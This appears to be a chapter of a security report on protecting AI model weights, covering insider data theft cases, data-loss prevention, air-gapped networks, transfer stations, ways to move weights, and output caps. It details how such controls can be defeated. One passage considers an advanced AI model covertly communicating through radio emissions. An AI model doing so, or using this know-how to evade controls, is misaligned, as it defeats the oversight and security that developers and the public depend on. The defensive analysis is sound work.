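0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If eight independent layers each failed 10% of the time, all eight would fail together once in 100 million attempts. Real controls are seldom this reliable because they share staff, software and suppliers. For example, if the same administrator account controls both the list of approved drives and the log of connections, and attackers compromise it 5% of the time, each layer may still fail only 10% of the time overall. But both would fail together about 5.3% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. Adding six more layers that depend on the same account would still leave the figure above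 5%.

RAND's definition requires no arithmetic. Layers count as independent if the security team believes each would hold even if attackers had completely undermined all the others. By this standard, a software block on USB ports and a log on the same server are one layer, since someone who controls the server can change both. Sending the log to a separate network through a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, would leave a record that the intruder can't edit. RAND suggests this arrangement at SL4. Similarly, a door search and a monthly sweep are hardly independent if the same guards do both, since one bribed guard could undermine both.

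Testers have to examine each layer separately, and RAND counts a failure in any layer as a failure of the whole system's security, even if another layer stopped the attack. In the trial with the technician's drive, a guard who finds the drive at the door should record the result and let the tester continue to the server. Otherwise the company won't learn whether the port would have blocked the drive.

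## Blocking cloud storage, email and other network routes from staff computers

An employee who is blocked from copying files to an external drive may still be able to copy them over the network. Intel alleges that Jinfeng Luo, an engineer it was laying off, did this. Luo learned on 7 July that his job would end on 31 July, according to ITPro's *Laid off Intel engineer accused of stealing 18,000 files*. On 23 July he allegedly tried to copy a file from his work laptop to an external hard drive, but Intel's controls blocked the transfer. Five days later he allegedly connected a network-attached storage device (NAS), a box of drives that computers reach over a network, and managed to copy files to it. Over the next four days he allegedly took nearly 18,000 files, some marked "top secret". Security Boulevard's *Intel Sues Ex-Employee It Claims Stole 18,000 Company Files* (2025) gives the same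 sequence, though news reports disagree on whether it happened in 2024 or 2025.

A likely explanation is that Intel's rule covered USB drives but not network storage. The first attempt also deserved more attention. ITPro writes that the blocked transfer raised no red flags, although Luo had eight days left at the company. Intel detected the larger transfer and began an investigation. It says it then tried more than a dozen times to reach Luo, and on 31 October 2025 it sued him for $250,000 and the return of its files. *Former Intel Engineer Fights Trade Secret Suit* (Lidgett, 2026) reports that Luo asked the court in March 2026 to dismiss the case, saying Intel had not properly notified him of it.

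A company that bans removable drives also has to look at every other way a file can leave a staff computer. Most of these routes are used for ordinary work, so the company can rarely block them completely.

| Route | Ordinary use | Usual restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Sharing files with partners | Company accounts only |
| Email | Almost all outside business | Scan attachments and hold those that software can't read |
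| Code-hosting sites | Downloading open-source software | Allow downloads, block uploads |
| Messaging apps | Talking to colleagues | One app that the company manages |
| Remote-desktop tools | Technical support, working from home | The company's own tool, with file transfer off |
| Printing | Contracts, notices | Printers that record who printed what |
| Photographs of screens | None near sensitive work | No phones in the room, viewer's name on the screen |
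| Outside AI assistants | Writing and debugging code | A model that the company runs itself |

Outside AI assistants are the newest of these routes, and staff may not think of using them as sending data out of the company. In 2023 Samsung banned such tools on its devices after an engineer pasted source code into ChatGPT. AI developers can avoid this risk more easily than most companies because they can give staff their own model on their own servers.

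At RAND's SL1, the company trusts employees to keep sensitive information on company systems. SL2 prohibits personal use of work devices, and at SL3, software enforces such rules wherever feasible.

### Permitted destinations

The strictest network control is an allow-list, like the one at the USB port. Staff computers send all their traffic through a gateway that holds a list of permitted destinations. If a program tries to connect to a site that isn't on the list, the gateway refuses the connection and records the attempt.

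Allowing connections only to approved addresses suits servers that hold weights, because they may need only a handful of internal addresses. It is harder to apply to researchers' laptops, because researchers need journals, software libraries and suppliers' websites, and the list changes from week to week. If every new site takes a day to approve, staff will press for exceptions or work on their own computers. A reasonable compromise is to let staff read most sites but send files to only a few.

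An internet gateway can't stop a laptop from copying files to network-attached storage (NAS) on the same desk, because the files never cross the internet, so the laptop's own firewall has to block connections to local storage. The laptop must also use the gateway when its owner is at home or connected through a phone. RAND's SL2 partly meets this requirement by allowing sensitive work only from the internal network or through a VPN, an encrypted connection to that network.

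### Reading outgoing traffic

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a gateway can normally identify where a file is going but not what it contains. To read the contents, a company can install its own certificate on every work computer. The gateway then decrypts each connection, checks the contents and encrypts them again before sending them on. RAND mentions such certificates at SL2, among the monitoring software a device must have before joining the internal network.

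Some programs refuse to connect through a gateway that decrypts their traffic, so the company has to exempt or ban them. Many companies also exempt banking and medical sites to protect staff privacy. If someone encrypts a file before sending it, the gateway removes only the outer layer of encryption and still can't read the file.

Inspection also means that a great deal of confidential material passes through the gateway in readable form, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can read it. Outside vendors add to the risk. RAND's examples of vendors with access to sensitive information include a firm that handles a company's data-loss alerts. Attackers who break into that firm may reach its customers' data without entering the customers' networks.

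### Work accounts and personal accounts

A list of allowed destinations doesn't distinguish between two accounts on the same service. If a company stores its files with a cloud provider, the list must include that provider, which also lets employees reach any personal accounts they have there.

Some cloud services let a company restrict sign-ins from its network to its own accounts. The company's gateway adds a header to each sign-in request naming the organisation whose accounts are allowed, and the service rejects all others. The gateway has to decrypt the traffic to do this. Staff can still sign in with a work account and share a folder with a personal one, so the company has to restrict outside sharing separately.

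Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom the US government prosecuted, uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Google could hardly have blocked Google Cloud, its own hosting service. According to a later indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 files, which described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding took the documents to build a startup in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

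The original indictment, of March 2024, describes how Google found out. Ding had pasted the contents of files into a note-taking program on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. When Google noticed a further upload in December 2023, Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material he held. Google searched its records of his network activity, and found the uploads from the year before, only after learning later that month that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

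So Google had the evidence in its logs for many months, but nobody had looked for it. The door records were also misleading. Prosecutors quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his badge to make it appear that he was in the office.

Unlike Luo's case, Ding's has led to a conviction. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence was insufficient to show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September he was sentenced to a year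 less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Separating work from personal life also keeps intruders out. RAND traces the breach of the password manager LastPass to an employee's personal computer, where a media program had gone without a security update for more than two years. Rules on work laptops can't protect home computers, so employers should block staff from opening work accounts on them.

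### Matching the contents

Data-loss prevention software checks outgoing files for material the company wants to keep internal. The simplest versions look for labels such as "confidential" or for exact copies of known files. Removing the label defeats the first check, and any change to the file defeats the second.

Better software compares passages. It takes every run of, say, ten consecutive words in a confidential document and stores a hash of each one, then does the same with the outgoing file:

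share matched = passages that also appear in confidential documents ÷ all passages in the outgoing file

Suppose someone pastes 500 words from a confidential report into a new file of 600 words. The new file has 591 ten-word passages, and 491 of them (83%) match the report. Renaming the file doesn't change this, nor does saving it as a PDF if the software can extract the text. This method could have caught documents that someone copied the way Ding did. It works much less well on rewritten text, and it needs text recognition to read a picture of a page.

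No kind of matching works on encrypted files, but the software can detect that it can't read them, and a company can hold them until somebody explains them. Weights contain no words to match, so the best clue is file size, as in searches for stray copies. The company can hold any large file that the software doesn't recognise.

False alarms limit how strict the software can be. If 2,000 employees each send 50 files a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, the security team gets 100 false alarms every day. The team will probably raise the threshold for alerts or stop reading them carefully.

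xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Li renamed and compressed confidential files, then copied them from a work laptop to storage under his own control on 25 July 2025. The complaint doesn't specify whether this was a drive or an online account. Li also allegedly deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days after the alleged copying, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

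xAI detected the copying on 11 August through routine security monitoring, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*. That was 17 days after the event and ten days after Li's last day at work. Deleting logs on the laptop evidently didn't remove every trace, which is a good reason to keep logs somewhere else. xAI says that Li then admitted the theft in a handwritten document, with a lawyer present. It also says that he had changed the password of an account holding the files, Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports.

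The safeguards xAI lists in the complaint include staff training, background checks, disk encryption and NIST's SP 800-171 as a baseline. Disk encryption doesn't stop a laptop's own user from uploading its files. The list doesn't mention any block on uploads to personal accounts, but it is not complete, so xAI may have had one.

On 2 September 2025 a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary order against Li. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required him to hand over his devices and accounts for examination, and barred him from work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion of its files. Such an order preserves the situation while a case continues and is not a finding of liability. xAI also sued OpenAI, but the same judge dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026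 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take the secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). That ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it does not settle whether Li copied the files.

### Screens without files

A remote workspace avoids many of these problems by keeping files on a company server, so a stolen laptop doesn't contain them. The employee's programs also run on the server, and the laptop receives only video of the desktop. The company turns off copying and pasting between the two machines, file transfer, local printing and access to the laptop's drives.

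Blocking network routes does not stop an employee from photographing the screen with a phone, and software on the computer cannot detect this because no file moves. In February 2026, US prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with taking secrets about processors from Google and other companies, partly by sending hundreds of files to a messaging platform. According to the indictment, Google's security systems detected this in 2023 and the company cut off one engineer's access. That engineer's husband worked for a different company, and she later allegedly took about two dozen photographs of his work screen the night before the couple travelled to Iran.

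Displaying the viewer's name faintly across the screen may deter people from photographing it and helps investigators trace a photograph that surfaces later. Otherwise the developer has to keep phones out of the room, which is practical for a few rooms but not for people who work from home.

Photographs are a much greater danger to documents than to weights. At ten seconds a page, someone could photograph 2,000 pages in under six hours. A screen showing 5,000 characters of raw data displays about 2,500 bytes of weights, so capturing all of Kimi K3 would take 624 million photographs, or about 20 years at one a second. Software could display the data more densely, so the developer should also control which programs run in the workspace.

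### What the cases say about weights

None of these four cases is known to have involved the theft of model weights. They mostly involved documents and code, which are far smaller. If Luo's files averaged 1 MB, the 18,000 files totalled 18 GB and could have crossed a 1 Gbit/s office link in under three minutes. Kimi K3's weights would take about three and a half hours over the same link. An alarm for unusually large transfers therefore has much more time to work when someone is stealing a model's weights.

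The cases are more useful as evidence about timing. Luo allegedly took some 4,500 files a day, which any count of copied files should flag. Ding averaged about three a day over almost a year, which is hardly more than normal work. Closer monitoring of people who are about to leave would have covered Luo but not Li, who resigned after the alleged copying. Google found Ding's earlier uploads because it learned of his business, not because of a network alarm. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report that similarly found that in almost 40% of cases that ended in an employee's conviction for taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

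Access to documents is also hard to restrict, because some staff need them for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that research ideas are spread across code, documentation, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. They mainly recommend dividing the work so that few people know all of it. Access to weights is easier to restrict, because hardly anyone needs to see the numbers themselves.

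### Using weights without holding a copy

SL2 already requires weights to stay on servers, and RAND repeats this rule in a separate list of controls for model weights. But someone who can read the files on a server can usually copy them to a laptop. SL3 prevents this by letting authorised staff work with the weights only through software interfaces that never give them a readable copy, so staff computers hold no readable copy of the weights that a thief or careless employee could upload.

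RAND describes three kinds of interface and limits how many people may use the more flexible ones. It sets a separate, lower limit on how many people can make an authorised copy.

| Access | What staff can do | What protects the weights | Most people allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified functions | Send inputs and receive results | The security team has checked that each function is hard to abuse | No fixed number; only trusted researchers for training functions |
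| Code with capped output | Run any code next to the weights | A limit on the total data that comes back | 100 |
| Isolated network | Work with the weights freely | No outside connections, and no devices in or out of the room | 50 |
| Authorised copying | Set up the model in a new place | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy | 20 |

Certified functions cover most everyday use, in which a customer or employee sends text and receives text while the model stays on the server. Researchers who want to adjust a model's behaviour need more, so RAND suggests two further functions. The first runs a numerical form of the text through the model and returns the results from the last layer. The researcher works out how those results should change and sends correction signals, called gradients, to the second function, which passes them backwards through the model and returns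 the corresponding gradients for the input. The researcher can use these to improve the input or other parts of a system around the model without reading the weights.

Checking such functions takes skill. RAND warns that code can leak the weights without copying them directly. If a function returns one weight at a time, a program can call it repeatedly to get them all. Functions that let the user choose how to score the model's output are also risky, because an engineer could work out the weights from the scores. RAND therefore wants the code that accesses the weights to be small and simple, with as little outside software as possible, and wants the security team to keep attacking the interface to find mistakes.

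The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. Restricted interfaces make the number less important, since people who can only run experiments are less dangerous than people who can copy the weights. They also slow work, because permissions expire and need renewing, and sensitive actions wait for a security review.

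An attacker who takes over a researcher's laptop may still be able to use the interface in the researcher's name and get whatever it returns, so the interface's output also needs limits and monitoring. The laptop may also hold the researcher's code and notes, and the developer still depends on the gateway and the people who read its alerts to protect those.

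## Air-gapped networks and the transfer of data across the gap

An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so its security doesn't depend on someone configuring an internet gateway correctly and reading its alerts. An intruder in another country can't log in to the network or send instructions to malware running on it, and an employee can't upload files from it to a personal account.

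People working inside an air-gapped network still need updates, data and spare parts, and people outside need their results. All of these have to cross the gap, and files are usually carried across on a drive or disc.

| What crosses | Direction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | In | Malicious code |
| New training data | In | Infected or deliberately misleading files |
| Spare parts and new servers | In | Altered hardware |
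| Research results | Out | Hidden data, research secrets |
| Failed parts | Out, unless staff destroy them inside | Leftover weights |
| A finished model | Out to another site | Theft of the whole model |

Delay matters most for security updates. RAND's SL3 requires production systems to install critical updates within seven days. The same limit applies at SL5, so an isolated SL5 network needs at least one software delivery a week. With monthly deliveries, a flaw disclosed the day after a delivery could stay unpatched for four weeks.

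Moving researchers onto an air-gapped network disrupts their work, but a company can prepare early. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to chief information security officers, suggests starting with steps that hardly affect productivity, such as installing extra network cables before anyone needs them. Another is to record, with employees' consent, which internet domains they use, so that the company knows what the isolated network will have to replace.

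### One file in

A transfer station is the guarded point where staff check data before they cross the gap. Suppose an engineer inside needs a repair manual from the maker of a network card, and the manual is a PDF on the maker's website. It could cross in five steps:

1. **Registered drive.** A colleague outside downloads the manual and copies it to a drive that the company uses only for inward transfers. The station refuses any drive whose serial number is not in its register.
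2. **Malware scan.** A computer connected to neither network reads the drive and checks the file with scanners from several makers.
3. **Format rebuilding.** Software extracts the text and pictures and makes a new PDF from them. It leaves out scripts, attachments and anything else a manual doesn't need, so it can remove malicious code that no scanner recognises.
4. **Data diode.** The station sends the new file through a one-way link to a computer on the isolated network.
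5. **Release.** That computer holds the file until a second person has compared it with the engineer's request.

The drive never enters the isolated network, so altered firmware on it can attack only the station. Staff can wipe the station's computer after each batch and reinstall its software from a trusted copy. This is worth doing because the scanners and the rebuilding software have to open hostile files and have flaws that those files could exploit.

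A data diode typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The protected side has nothing to transmit with, so no change of settings can reverse the flow. Computers normally confirm each piece of a file as it arrives and request any missing pieces, but nothing can travel back through a diode. The sender therefore adds extra data from which the receiver can repair small errors, and a hash for checking whether the repair worked. If the repair failed, somebody has to request the file again by another route.

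Data diodes can still be fast. RAND mentions a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 TB, and a 10 Gbit/s diode would transfer 10 TB in a little over two hours.

Rebuilding works for documents and pictures but not for programs, because a program with parts missing usually won't run. Staff can check a program's digital signature, test it on a separate machine, or build it themselves from source code they have reviewed. A signature proves only who signed the program. In 2020 attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds put malicious code into updates that the company then signed and sent to thousands of customers.

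The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires a similar process for all outside data. Data arrive in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems and stay there until they pass automated screening. Files that fail go into quarantine, where people review all of them or a sample. The developer also records which version of the screening software checked which data, so that it can rescan the data when the software improves.

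If malicious code gets through these controls, the diode stops it from sending anything back by the same route. The code could still damage the network or wait for data to leave by another route.

### One result out

Outgoing files need a different check from incoming files because they could leak sensitive data, whereas incoming files could run malicious code. Suppose a researcher on the isolated network wants to take out a 3 MB table of test scores from a finished experiment.

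The researcher files a request stating what the file contains, who needs it and why. RAND recommends that several people review anything that leaves, and that such transfers be rare. One reviewer might be a colleague who understands the experiment and can tell whether the file matches its description, and another might come from the security team. Their work is easier if the station accepts only simple formats, such as plain text. The station can also round the numbers. If a table has 10,000 scores with 15 digits each, three digits are probably enough for any reader, while the other 12 could hide about 50 KB of data. That is far less than a model's weights, but enough for more than 1,500 encryption keys.

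A transfer officer then encrypts the approved file and writes it to a new write-once disc. A CD is small enough to meet RAND's limit of one hundredth of the size of the weights, and the monthly allowance of 50 GB would fill 71 CDs. The log records the file's hash and size, the disc's number, the people who approved the file and the person who carried the disc. When the recipient has copied the file, someone destroys the disc.

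Discs used for outward transfers should never come back in, and drives used for inward transfers should never go out, because a drive that travels in both directions can carry malicious code in on one trip and stolen files out on the next.

The small disc does much less to protect research ideas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as compact and easy to transfer. Thiergart pointed out in the 2025 conference talk *Security* that an important idea may be only a couple of lines of code. That code would fit in the 3 MB table many times over, so protecting the idea depends on reviewers who would recognise it.

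### The SL5 Standard's design

Thiergart and colleagues divide the developer's protected systems into a wider air-gapped network, where most research takes place, and isolated weight enclaves inside it.

| | Wider network | Weight enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Coding, research, experiments run by AI models | Training, running, adjusting and studying the protected models |
| Code | Unreviewed code may run in confined environments | Only tested and signed code; no interactive programming |
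| Location | Several sites, including offices | One facility per enclave |
| Connections | Encrypted lines between sites | Capped output to the wider network; no direct link to another enclave |

The division lets researchers try new code quickly without running it next to the weights. It also applies to AI models that do research. A model may run inside an enclave and propose an experiment, but the experiment runs outside the enclave, with few privileges.

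The wider network is "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to outside networks, but it may still cover several cities. Thiergart explained in her 2025 talk that it would be extremely hard to get all of a company's engineers to move to the desert, where the data centres are. The draft therefore allows an office in San Francisco to connect to a distant data centre, provided both meet all the requirements.

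Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The US military's SIPRNet also uses encrypted lines to connect sites around the world. But an attacker who gets through both devices has a remote route into the network, which a network confined to one isolated room doesn't have. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether long-distance lines can withstand the most capable states, even with several encryption devices. When a developer describes a network as air-gapped, it is worth asking whether any cables leave the building.

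Each enclave must fit within one facility, but the draft does not specify whether it needs its own rack, room or building. An enclave can send small amounts of data to another through the wider network, within the output cap. Cables that carry an enclave's traffic out of the hardened area must run through reinforced pipes or have alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted.

The hardened areas follow ICD 705, the US directive on rooms for the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with soundproofing. Windows are prohibited unless a safety code requires them, and any that are required must not open and must block radio signals and the view from outside. Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside.

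Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is left out in the room, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Running servers can't be put in a safe at night, so the 5-minute limit seems to apply. In 5 minutes, an intruder with a drive that writes 1 GB a second could still copy 300 GB, nearly the size of the smallest copy of Kimi K3. The ports and drive bays therefore have to keep an intruder from connecting a drive until the guards arrive.

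A government agency normally accredits such rooms. In the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager does so, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to let US developers switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Because construction is slow, a company could do that only if it had built the rooms beforehand.

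### Frontier models on classified networks

Governments already run commercial models on isolated networks. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had trained o3 elsewhere, so the weights had to cross into that network.

More transfers across air gaps are likely. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the two companies will run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres accredited as intelligence facilities. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the US Department of War also plans to let AI companies train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centres. A copy trained this way may contain secrets from the data,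 so it presumably couldn't return to the company's ordinary network.

Accrediting a room under the rules for intelligence facilities does not secure its network against the theft of weights, because those rules are mainly about keeping out intruders and eavesdroppers. A developer also has to stop authorised people from carrying out several terabytes of data.

In 2025 Thiergart called it an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a partly positive answer, proposing data centres that only run trained models and have strict internal divisions, data diodes and mathematically verified rules for passing data between the divisions. RAND considers proven technology enough to build them today, whereas in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible.

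The proposal covers only a narrow part of a developer's work. The centres would run fixed software, with limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and its next step is detailed design and prototyping. Researchers who change their code every day would still need something like the wider network in the draft standard.

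### Two ways to move a model

A developer that trains a model in one place and runs it in another has to move the weights. RAND's 2024 study and the draft standard differ on what may carry them.

RAND makes one exception to its limits on what may leave a completely isolated network. It allows the weights to leave, but only inside a special version of a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed device that uses a secret key on request but never reveals it. RAND's version would hold a whole model and let people run or fine-tune it, but its hardware would be unable to output the weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

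Thiergart and colleagues instead require any transfer above an enclave's output cap to travel on encrypted physical media with "appropriate physical safeguards", which they do not specify. The cap is supposed to be so low that sending out a model is impractical, so moving a model to another enclave will always exceed it. Their approach therefore allows an encrypted drive to carry the whole model, which RAND's rule forbids.

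RAND's approach would protect the weights better at the destination, because its device would keep them inside even while people used the model. Someone has to decrypt an encrypted drive there, and an insider might then steal the decrypted copy. A thief could also copy the encrypted data in transit and wait years for the key to leak. RAND's rule is simpler to enforce at the door, because guards never have to distinguish an approved drive from another in an identical case.

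An encrypted drive may be safer in transit than a hardware security module (HSM) because the drive's key can travel separately, so anyone who steals the drive gets only unreadable data. An HSM holds both the weights and the means to decrypt them, and a thief could spend years trying to open it in a laboratory. RAND suggests a government standard for the HSM's enclosure but warns that meeting it may not be enough.

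Drives also already exist, whereas RAND leaves basic questions about the device unanswered, including how to copy weights from one device to another and how to stop users from reconstructing the weights from the device's outputs. RAND's precedent for the device is the hardware that protects the keys behind internet security certificates. Those keys are tiny, but a frontier model runs on many chips that must constantly exchange data.

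Neither document lists all the safeguards a shipment would need. A reasonable set would be:

| | Encrypted drive | Tamper-proof device |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Held apart from the drive, by two people | Stays inside the device |
| Journey | Two couriers, a sealed case, a record of each handover | The same, plus sensors that trigger erasure if someone opens the device |
| Arrival | Staff check seals and serial number before the sender releases the key | The device proves its identity before the sender authorises it to start |
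| Loss | The sender destroys every copy of the key | The sender withholds authorisation, but a capable thief may still open the device |
| Main remaining risk | Copying after decryption | A flaw in the enclosure or the permitted functions |

Splitting the key between two people is simple. The sender generates a random number as long as the key and combines the two bit by bit:

part A = random number
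part B = key XOR part A
key = part A XOR part B

XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. One person holds part A and another holds part B. Either part alone looks random and reveals nothing about the key. Thiergart and colleagues suggest split knowledge of this general kind for sensitive operations. They also want at least one person from the highest clearance tier to take part in any operation on the weights.

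The disagreement may shrink as hardware improves. The draft standard also calls for AI accelerators that receive encrypted data and decrypt it only inside the chip. The sender could then encrypt a drive so that only the accelerators at the destination could read it, and nobody there would hold the key. This would provide much of what RAND wants from its device, but current accelerators don't meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats their protections cover, and that current designs can't prevent someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data.

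Until better hardware is available, an encrypted drive is a defensible way to move a finished model between two equally well-guarded sites a few times a year, provided each transfer has the approvals that RAND requires for any full copy. Using one to send a model to a customer's site is much harder to justify, because the developer doesn't control who can read the weights there after decryption.

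### A shipment between two sites

Training across several sites would require far more shipments, because each site calculates changes to the model's parameters and the sites must then combine their results. Thiergart and colleagues warn that their rules may make such training infeasible. They suggest one speculative workaround, in which sites carry out reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores) and exchange their updates once a day on physical media.

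For a model with as many parameters as Kimi K3, an update at 16 bits per parameter takes up 5.6 TB. Suppose the drive writes and reads at 3 GB/s and the sites are six hours apart by road:

- Writing the update takes 31 minutes.
- The journey takes 6 hours.
- Reading the update takes another 31 minutes.

The whole transfer takes about 7 hours:

5.6 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 7 hours ≈ 1.8 Gbit/s

The van moves data nearly twice as fast as the 1 Gbit/s office link used in earlier examples, but with a longer delay. Ordinary training combines results after every step, which is 1,440 times a day if a step takes one minute. With a daily exchange, each site would train alone for 1,440 steps, and the two versions of the model might then differ too much to combine well. Reinforcement learning may tolerate the delay better, because much of the time is spent on practice that each site can do separately,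 but Thiergart and colleagues don't present any test of this.

Daily shipments also increase the chance of losing one. Two sites that each send a drive every day make 730 shipments a year. If one in 10,000 goes missing, the chance of losing at least one is about 7%. A lost drive would contain only an update, not the complete model, but someone who already had an older copy might be able to use the update to improve it.

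RAND's rules would prohibit the daily exchange. Under its limit of 50 GB a month, a single 5.6 TB update would take more than nine years to send out. Its HSM might provide an alternative, but RAND has not settled whether such devices should synchronise weights during training. A developer following RAND would probably have to train each model within one isolated network. The draft standard is more open to change, since Thiergart and colleagues have asked for evidence on whether network links between enclaves could be secure enough.

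### How attackers have crossed air gaps

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack on an isolated network. It reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. RAND notes that it used at least four zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

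Accounts differ on how Stuxnet got into the plant. Some researchers traced its first infections to companies that supplied the plant. The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence helped bring it in. In both accounts, someone with an ordinary reason to be there helped the code cross the gap, knowingly or not. Stealing a model is harder in one respect, because the thief has to cross the gap in both directions, while the saboteurs did not need to get any data back out.

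*Jumping the air gap*, a 2021 review by the security company ESET, examined 17 sets of attack tools that researchers had found over about 15 years, including Stuxnet and the Agent.btz worm. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature to start their code. ESET found no evidence that any of them used sound, radio or other hidden signals.

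Three later cases fit the same pattern:

- In 2023 the security company Kaspersky described malware that infected removable drives to steal data from isolated systems at industrial organisations in Eastern Europe.
- In 2024 ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had used USB drives against a South Asian embassy in Belarus and a European government organisation. The group had built two separate sets of tools for air-gapped systems in five years.
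- In February 2026 the security company Zscaler described a campaign by the North Korean group APT37 that used removable drives to pass commands and stolen data between isolated and connected computers.

All 17 tool sets and all three later campaigns relied on USB drives. This is strong evidence that drives deserve the most attention, but it doesn't mean other routes are safe. Security companies find malware largely by examining infected computers and drives. They are much less likely to find a bribed courier or a chip altered in the factory, and some attacks have probably never been discovered.

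All the tools in ESET's review also targeted Windows. AI clusters mostly run Linux, so these tools wouldn't work on them, but a state that wanted a frontier model could write new ones. A transfer station may run Windows, especially if it has to open office documents.

None of these attackers is known to have stolen model weights. The espionage tools mainly collected documents, which fit easily on a drive already in use. Weights would take longer, but if staff reused a 64 GB drive for transfers in both directions, malware could take out the 330 GB copy of Kimi K3 in six trips. If staff used one-way drives and write-once discs instead, the malware would have to get its data past the reviewers.

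### Leaks by radio, sound and light

Computers give off radio waves, sound and light, and malware can alter these to send data without a connection. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have published many laboratory demonstrations, with rates of about 15 bits a minute by sound, 1,000 bits a second by radio and 4,000 bits a second by light. Sending the 330 GB copy of Kimi K3 by light would take 21 years. A 256-bit encryption key would take 17 minutes by sound and less than a second by radio or light. Each method needs malware already on the machine and a receiver close enough to pick up the signal.

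Thiergart and colleagues also consider that an advanced AI model might use radio emissions to communicate secretly. They want shielding around the hardened rooms and, for systems that process protected models, shielded racks that reduce signals by 100 decibels, or to one ten-billionth of their power. Whether the racks need that much shielding is still an open question. The draft also requires accelerators to store keys in a separate part of the chip that the server cannot read, so that malware on the server cannot transmit those keys even if it has a strong signal.

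## Limits on how much data may leave

Few developers can put a frontier model behind a complete air gap, because customers and researchers need what it produces. An output cap leaves a connection open but limits how much data can leave through it in a given time. If a system can send out only a small fraction of its weights in a year, stealing them over the network is slow even when nobody notices the theft:

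years to steal a model = effective size ÷ output allowed per year

With a cap of 50 GB a year, a thief would need 20 years to copy out a 1 TB model. If the effective size (the least data that would still give the thief a useful model) is 100 GB, the theft would take two years. The cap works even if the attack goes undetected, so encrypting or renaming the stolen files doesn't help the thief.

Two years is a long time commercially; Moonshot released a successor to Kimi K3 after about four months. But an old model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous, so a developer worried about misuse needs a longer delay than one worried about competitors.

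### Software, gateways and hardware

The simplest cap is a program on the server that holds the weights. It gives each account an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum, and stops sending when the allowance runs out:

most data that can leave in time *T* = maximum stored allowance + refill rate × *T*

Suppose the allowance refills at 1,585 bytes a second, which is 50 GB a year, and can build up to 100 MB. A researcher can take out a 100 MB file at once but must then wait 17.5 hours for the full allowance to return. At most 237 MB can leave in any day. An intruder who controls the server can defeat the limit by changing the counter or switching the program off.

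A gateway moves the counter to a separate machine that all outgoing traffic must pass through, so an intruder has to break into that machine as well. The gateway can also add up the traffic from every server, which matters if the intruder takes a small piece of the model from each of a thousand machines. But the gateway is still a computer running software, and an administrator, or someone using an administrator's account, can raise the limit.

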